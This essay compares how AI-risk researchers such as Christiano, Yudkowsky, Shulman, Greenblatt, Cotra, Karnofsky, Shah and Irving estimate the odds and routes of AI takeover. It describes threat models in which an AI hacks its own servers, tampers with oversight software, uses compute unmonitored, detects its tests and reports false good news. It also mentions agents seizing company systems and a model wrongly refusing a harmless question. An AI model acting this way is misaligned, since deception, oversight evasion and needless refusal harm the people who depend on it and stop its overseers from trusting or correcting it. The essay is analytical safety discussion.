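In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky had very different plans and probabilities, although both thought that alignment was hard and that companies should take far more care. One reader of their exchanges that year wondered why the disagreement mattered, since they seemed to differ only about what the world would look like shortly before the end. That description was too simple then, but it is more accurate now.

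In his September 2026 statement, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) gives the passage in Italian. MIRI also predicts that people will lose control of superintelligence, under a similar condition about methods, but it says everyone will then die, whereas Christiano says most people could. Two months after the statement, he told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe" even over the next six to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not belong to MIRI, wrote in thezvi that Christiano's claim about an incident that snowballs into a takeover is true for "Yudkowsky-style reasons".

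The largest remaining disagreement is over whether alignment can improve in time. Yudkowsky told Patel in 2023 that nobody would solve alignment in a few years. He thought the best use of a long halt would be to make people smarter, and he would have exempted from the halt AI that worked only on biology and had not trained on internet text. He called this and his other ideas Hail Mary passes. Christiano would use a pause to secure the companies and then continue under better control, with AI doing much of the alignment research. If Yudkowsky is right, such a pause would delay the disaster only for as long as it lasted.

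Christiano and Yudkowsky have moved closer on what a pause should cover. Yudkowsky warned Patel in 2023 that a cap on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms would keep making models more capable with the same computing power. The halt to algorithmic progress that Christiano proposed in 2026 would prevent this, though he reached the idea by different reasoning.

They still disagree about how likely things are to go well. Christiano gave even odds of a good outcome if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, which Yudkowsky regards as close to certain death. Someone who accepts Christiano's odds has a very strong reason to slow down, but can also think it worthwhile to sit on a committee at OpenAI and try to improve them.

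MIRI's leaders do not appear to have answered Christiano's 2026 statements directly. The closest thing to a reply is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book came out. It appeared on 16 September, a week after he announced that he was joining the board. It covers many of the events that also alarmed him, from Mythos's hacking ability to the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain that OpenAI did not come "kinda-sorta clean" until the end of July, and that later investigations showed something much worse than the first announcements had implied.

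Yudkowsky and MIRI rely on METR and Cotra, both close to Christiano, to investigate incidents, so the two sides now draw on the same few reports.

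## Do others of similar outlook agree with him?

Researchers who share Christiano's two main positions mostly agree that AI could take control from people, but they disagree about how soon, by what route, and whether present methods could prevent it. In long interviews, Carl Shulman, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Rohin Shah, Ryan Greenblatt and Geoffrey Irving all reason about AI built by present methods, and none relies on the overnight leap from an ordinary world that Yudkowsky describes.

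### Shulman's takeover starts inside the company

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel in June 2023 that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he had hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare. Christiano had given almost the same odds, 22%, two months earlier, but for a broader event. Shulman counted only cases in which AI overthrows governments by force or trickery, while Christiano also counted takeovers that people drift into.

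In Shulman's account, the controls on AI are all software: the program that adjusts a model after feedback, the tools for examining its internal workings, and the limits on what it may do online. An AI that can break into the servers it runs on can change all of these without escaping. Few sites have enough chips to run it, and governments can identify them, so it does better to stay where it is and keep reporting good news to its owners. People then build factories, robots and weapons with its help, because they think they have solved alignment and fear that a rival country will get ahead. Eventually, a largely automated army ignores an order.

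An AI that had to act sooner would rely on methods that depend more on intelligence than on equipment. Shulman's examples were stealing money online (as North Korea does), hiring people under false pretences, and designing an infectious disease.

In Christiano's February 2023 talk, AI could take over because people had already put it in charge of nearly everything. In Shulman's version, AI could take over while in charge of much less. This is closer to the danger Christiano described in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had taken over part of the company's own systems.

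Patel was surprised that Shulman wasn't more pessimistic. Shulman replied that AI systems would find a conspiracy extraordinarily hard to run, because training pushes them to give whatever answer people rate highest. He said people can ask for a plan to put down a robot rebellion, or for an experiment that would show whether an AI is lying, and reward the best ones. Conspiring AIs would then have to keep giving people the best evidence against themselves, which no human conspirators have had to do.

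He therefore thought people would have two chances. Developers can put early systems in many tempting situations while those systems are still bad at recognising tests, and this may keep bad motives from developing. If it doesn't, people can still get alignment research out of disloyal AI as long as they control the servers. The first chance looks weaker now that OpenAI's Astra can detect about half of its tests.

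Christiano shared some of this optimism. When Patel asked him that October whether lie detectors would work on AI, he thought they probably would, because an interrogator could look inside the AI, rewind it and question a million copies. He made an exception for an AI that training had selected for lying well, which developers could produce by accident if they punish every lie they catch.

### How fast could software improve?

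Patel also asked Christiano where he disagreed with Shulman, and Christiano said the biggest issue was probably error bars. Shulman pictured a very fast takeoff driven by better software, which Christiano found plausible but not that likely. He guessed that Shulman would give 60% to something he himself would give 20% or 30%.

He gave two reasons for doubt. AI and people might be good at different things for a long time, in which case AI would still need human colleagues and the takeoff would be more gradual. Software research might also run into diminishing returns, so a takeoff would require more electricity and chips. He gave even odds that an intelligence explosion from software alone was possible.

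Christiano accepted the form of Shulman's calculation of research feedback but was less sure of the data. He said one could argue that each doubling of research on machine learning had brought about a fourfold gain in efficiency. That is two doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, well above the level at which progress sustains itself. But researchers had also been getting more chips, so every couple of years they were working at a much larger scale, and much of their effort went into learning to use it. The research relevant to the current scale was smaller than the total, and so easier to double.

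As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose a field has done 100 person-years of research, does another 100, and becomes four times as efficient. If only 25 of the original 100 were useful at the new scale, the relevant research has grown from 25 to 125. Efficiency has doubled twice while relevant research has doubled 2.3 times, a ratio of about 0.9. At that ratio, progress would slow down if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

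Christiano added that Shulman had thought more about the evidence and that perhaps he should defer to Shulman. He has since moved toward Shulman's view, raising his estimate of sustained acceleration in 2026.

In 2023, Christiano and Shulman gave similar odds of AI takeover, but they must have reached them differently. Christiano put takeover at 22% and a fast software takeoff at 20–30%. If takeover could happen only in a fast takeoff, fast takeoffs would nearly always have to end in takeover. That is far more pessimistic than anything he has said, so much of his risk must have come from slower takeoffs. Shulman thought a fast takeoff 60% likely, so his whole figure could have come from fast takeoffs, even if people kept control in most of them.

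Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. In 2025 he told Wiblin there was a 25% chance that AI would be able to do everything needed to run an AI company within four years, and about a 50% chance by 2033. He thought an AI takeover could be surprisingly easy once people had handed research over to AI. One route was for the AI to use some of the company's computers without anyone monitoring it. He gave Patel an earlier date in *Ryan Greenblatt* in August 2026, when he expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031.

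He expected AI that beats people at any job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes, around 2033. But he also said that once AI research was fully automated, he would expect such AI within about a year. These figures are consistent because the median gap between two events can be shorter than the gap between their median dates. For example, if automation were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the stronger AI followed five years, one year and one year later respectively, the median dates would be 2031 and 2033, but the median gap would be one year.

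Greenblatt's median guess is that full automation would bring four or five years of AI progress in a single year, about half the ten years that Christiano considers possible. He bases this on what better methods achieve without more chips. He thinks that today's methods, with the same amount of computation as GPT-3 used in 2020, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. Better methods would then account for just over half of the progress since 2020, so five years of progress without more chips would take roughly eight years' worth of better methods.

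Patel doubted that AI could do this alone, because AI companies pay large sums for training material that human experts produce. Greenblatt replied that they spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt's comparison therefore doesn't show that companies could do without the experts. His stronger point was that training exercises have improved since 2024 mostly because companies know better which ones to build, and because AI does much of the building.

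They also disagreed about whether AI trained on research would become good at politics or running a company. Greenblatt said it might not need to, since AI good enough at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world anyway. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, without knowing what people were discussing in Parliament.

Greenblatt and Christiano differ mainly on timing. If Greenblatt's chance of full automation were spread evenly over the years up to his median date, it would be 10% to 12% a year. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than full automation, within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano also calls machine learning messier than mathematics, while Greenblatt thinks it is in some ways easier to train AI on. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast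 can see when they are halfway there, but half a proof may be worth nothing. Greenblatt gave his dates before METR reported on Anthropic in November, and that news changed Christiano's views a good deal, so some of the gap in their estimates may come from the dates of the interviews.

### The stories Cotra rejects

*AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) collects extracts from earlier 80,000 Hours interviews, including ones with Cotra, Karnofsky and Shah. None of the three gives odds of takeover in these extracts, so only their reasons can be compared with Christiano's.

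In her interview, Cotra rejected several stories that people attribute to her. In one, a robot cooks the family's cat because there is no ham in the fridge and it doesn't understand what people value. She expects AI to understand people very well and to know that the family would be upset. This worries her because an AI with a good model of the people who judge it can also deceive them. Christiano described the same danger to Filan when he said that an AI may learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true.

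She also doubts that an AI needs one simple long-term goal, such as making paper clips, to be dangerous. It could have impulses and contradictory wishes, as people do, and still not want people to control it with rewards. She thinks it unlikely that a company will stumble on a single insight and suddenly have a superhuman machine. She expected a couple of stages, perhaps no more, between GPT-4 and AI that could take over. Progress would be "terrifyingly fast, but still fairly continuous", and AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months.

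Cotra was not convinced by some researchers' view that AI can't be very good at science without pursuing goals of its own. She thought developers might be able to train a capable but short-sighted AI scientist without much difficulty, but she didn't know if they had the time or the will to do it. Christiano also thinks companies may skip work that is hard but possible.

He supported policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do, while she thought it more important to avoid training bigger models. She reasoned that a large model trained only to predict text needs just a small push to become one that acts. To predict how a story continues, it has to understand the consequences of the characters' actions, and it could use the same understanding to choose its own. She expected somebody to give it that push even if most people thought it a bad idea. A test of a model's abilities could miss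 this danger if nobody had yet pushed the model to act.

According to Audible's *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'* (2026), Cotra recently came third out of 413 people in forecasting AI developments. She sees a meaningful chance that the next 23 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. She was discussing AI companies' plan to have AI work out how to make AI safe, and Christiano's hopes for superintelligence now depend on much the same approach.

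### Would misaligned AI kill everyone?

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI risk. In his extract he disagrees with the view that people will all die if they fail to align AI and will be fine if they succeed. The extract is headed "probably won't all die", but he said only that it was really unclear whether everyone would die, even if huge numbers of AIs with their own values joined forces and took over.

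His main argument is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. An AI expanding through the galaxy could leave them a nice life on Earth while giving up almost none of its resources. Even within the solar system the loss would be small, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI would therefore need only a slight reason to spare people. It might suspect that it was living in a simulation run to test whether it would. Or it might reason that somewhere else in the universe, an AI with humanlike values had taken over from makers who resembled it, and that each AI could spare the other's makers without any contact between them.

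Karnofsky also expected AI to be only partly misaligned. Yudkowsky points to contraception as a sign that evolution failed to give people the goal it selected for, but Karnofsky noted that many people still want children, sometimes for reasons they can't explain. He took this to show that a mind can fail to acquire the intended goal and still care about many things close to it.

Christiano's view is similar, since he thought a takeover was about as likely to spare most people as to kill them. But Karnofsky's argument that sparing people would be a small sacrifice applies to an AI that is already secure, and Christiano worries about deaths during or soon after the transition. At that stage the AI's power stations and factories would all be on Earth and people might still be able to fight back, so leaving them alone would not be a small sacrifice, and the argument is much less reassuring about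 the first few years than about the long run.

Karnofsky disagreed more strongly with the idea that people will be fine if they align AI. He would still work on its dangers full time if he knew that AI would do exactly what people wanted. He thought that whoever led the way, or was least cautious, could end up with a great deal of power, and he saw no reason to think that a ruler with bad values would become nice once in power. This fits Christiano's 2023 figures, in which more than half of the probability he gave to a ruined future came from outcomes without an AI takeover.

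### What happens past human level?

Shah works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and has more faith in current methods. He expects AI's abilities to rise continuously, though at a speed that will feel crazy, so he doesn't expect one machine's values to settle the future at a single moment. He thinks aligned AI could gather resources and invent technology while people worked out what they wanted to do with them. Where people were uncertain, it could do nothing or fall back on a cautious default. He accepts the comparison with evolution as a reason to consider that training may produce the wrong goals, but doesn't think it can be used to judge how likely that is.

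Shah guessed, without much confidence, that he and more pessimistic researchers disagreed about whether AI will go through a sharp change. In their view, it eventually discovers the core of pursuing goals and gathering power, and oversight that had seemed to work becomes useless. He distinguished this from a fast takeoff. AI that improved itself between one model and the next could make the economy skip the four-year doubling Christiano predicted, without any such change in how the systems work. So if that prediction fails, as now seems possible, that alone won't show that present methods stop working.

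He differs from Christiano mainly over the value of theoretical work. He said that most conceptual arguments should change people's minds only slightly, and that he wasn't very interested in searching for a core idea that would make alignment feasible. He gave MIRI as an example, but the Alignment Research Center's work is also theoretical, and Christiano thinks it is worth doing even though it may well fail.

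Irving wrote the paper on debate with Christiano and Dario Amodei and was its first author. He has since been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence. He told Reed in an interview on 29 June 2026 that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, and that he expected a "phase shift" as AI passed human level.

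The shift Irving has in mind is mostly in supervision. An AI's abilities could rise smoothly past human level, but at some point people would stop being able to tell whether its work was good, and their feedback would no longer be very useful. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he compares this to the board game Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving was a decent amateur, and his play got worse when he played too many weak opponents.

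Irving also doesn't trust good behaviour to carry over to new situations. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models wouldn't make this mistake. Irving replied that a current Claude model had refused to answer a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

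Christiano designed amplification so that the supervisors would get stronger along with the AI. Irving doesn't think anyone has shown that such methods keep working. He said that nobody can prove it even in a simple mathematical model of superintelligence, and that today's AIs can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy falls. In 2022 Christiano saw no need for developers to make one big leap from weak to strong systems, but Irving thinks the move past human supervision is such a leap, even if each model is only slightly better than the one before.

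Reed asked Irving about one of Shah's reasons for worrying less. Shah had argued that developers will mostly train AI on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, and that AI won't learn to take over the world because that isn't a good strategy over such a short period. Irving called the argument completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, and writing the plan might take a week too.

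Irving's reply depends on how well the AI corrects its errors. Suppose a takeover takes 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. It would then complete all of them in fewer than one attempt in 100. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would succeed about 60% of the time. But some mistakes, such as getting caught, can't be repaired, so Shah's argument still partly holds for a plan that has to stay secret.

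Asked when to slow down, Irving said "Now". He mainly wants time for alignment research and for training methods that might be safer but two to ten times slower. Christiano wants a pause mainly so that companies can secure their models and methods. Irving also expects a slowdown to delay superintelligence only briefly.

### Why similar views lead to different odds

If progress is continuous, weaker AI will come before stronger AI, but that doesn't determine how much time people will have in between or how they will use it. Nor does studying present methods establish whether they will work on superintelligence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the debate paper together in 2018, but their views differ widely. Irving says Amodei already believed then that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving didn't believe this and still doesn't. Christiano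 thinks no single method has a better than even chance of working.

The table shows two invented people who both expect gradual AI takeoff and work on aligning present machine learning methods. Each percentage applies only if everything above it in the same column has happened.

| Question | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| Do present methods fail past human level? | 30% | 70% |
| Do researchers fail to fix them in time? | 40% | 70% |
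| Do developers go ahead anyway, and AI takes over? | 40% | 70% |
| Do most people die? | 30% | 50% |
| Overall chance of takeover | 5% | 34% |
| Overall chance that most people die | 1% | 17% |

The two differ by at most a factor of about two and a half on any one question, but one thinks a takeover is seven times as likely as the other does.

Irving's phase shift supports a high figure on the first question, and Shah's doubts about sharp changes support a low one. On the second, Greenblatt's scenario of several years of progress in one year would leave little time for repairs, though Shulman thinks people might get them from AI they can't trust. Christiano and Cotra doubt that companies will stop when they should, which affects the third question. Karnofsky's argument about cost affects only the fourth.

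The questions are linked, since a faster takeoff gives researchers less time to fix their methods and makes each company more afraid of stopping. Someone who changes their mind about speed can therefore greatly change their estimate of the odds of takeover. Christiano's own one-year estimate rose in autumn 2026, although he still thought that progress was continuous and that researchers should work on current methods.
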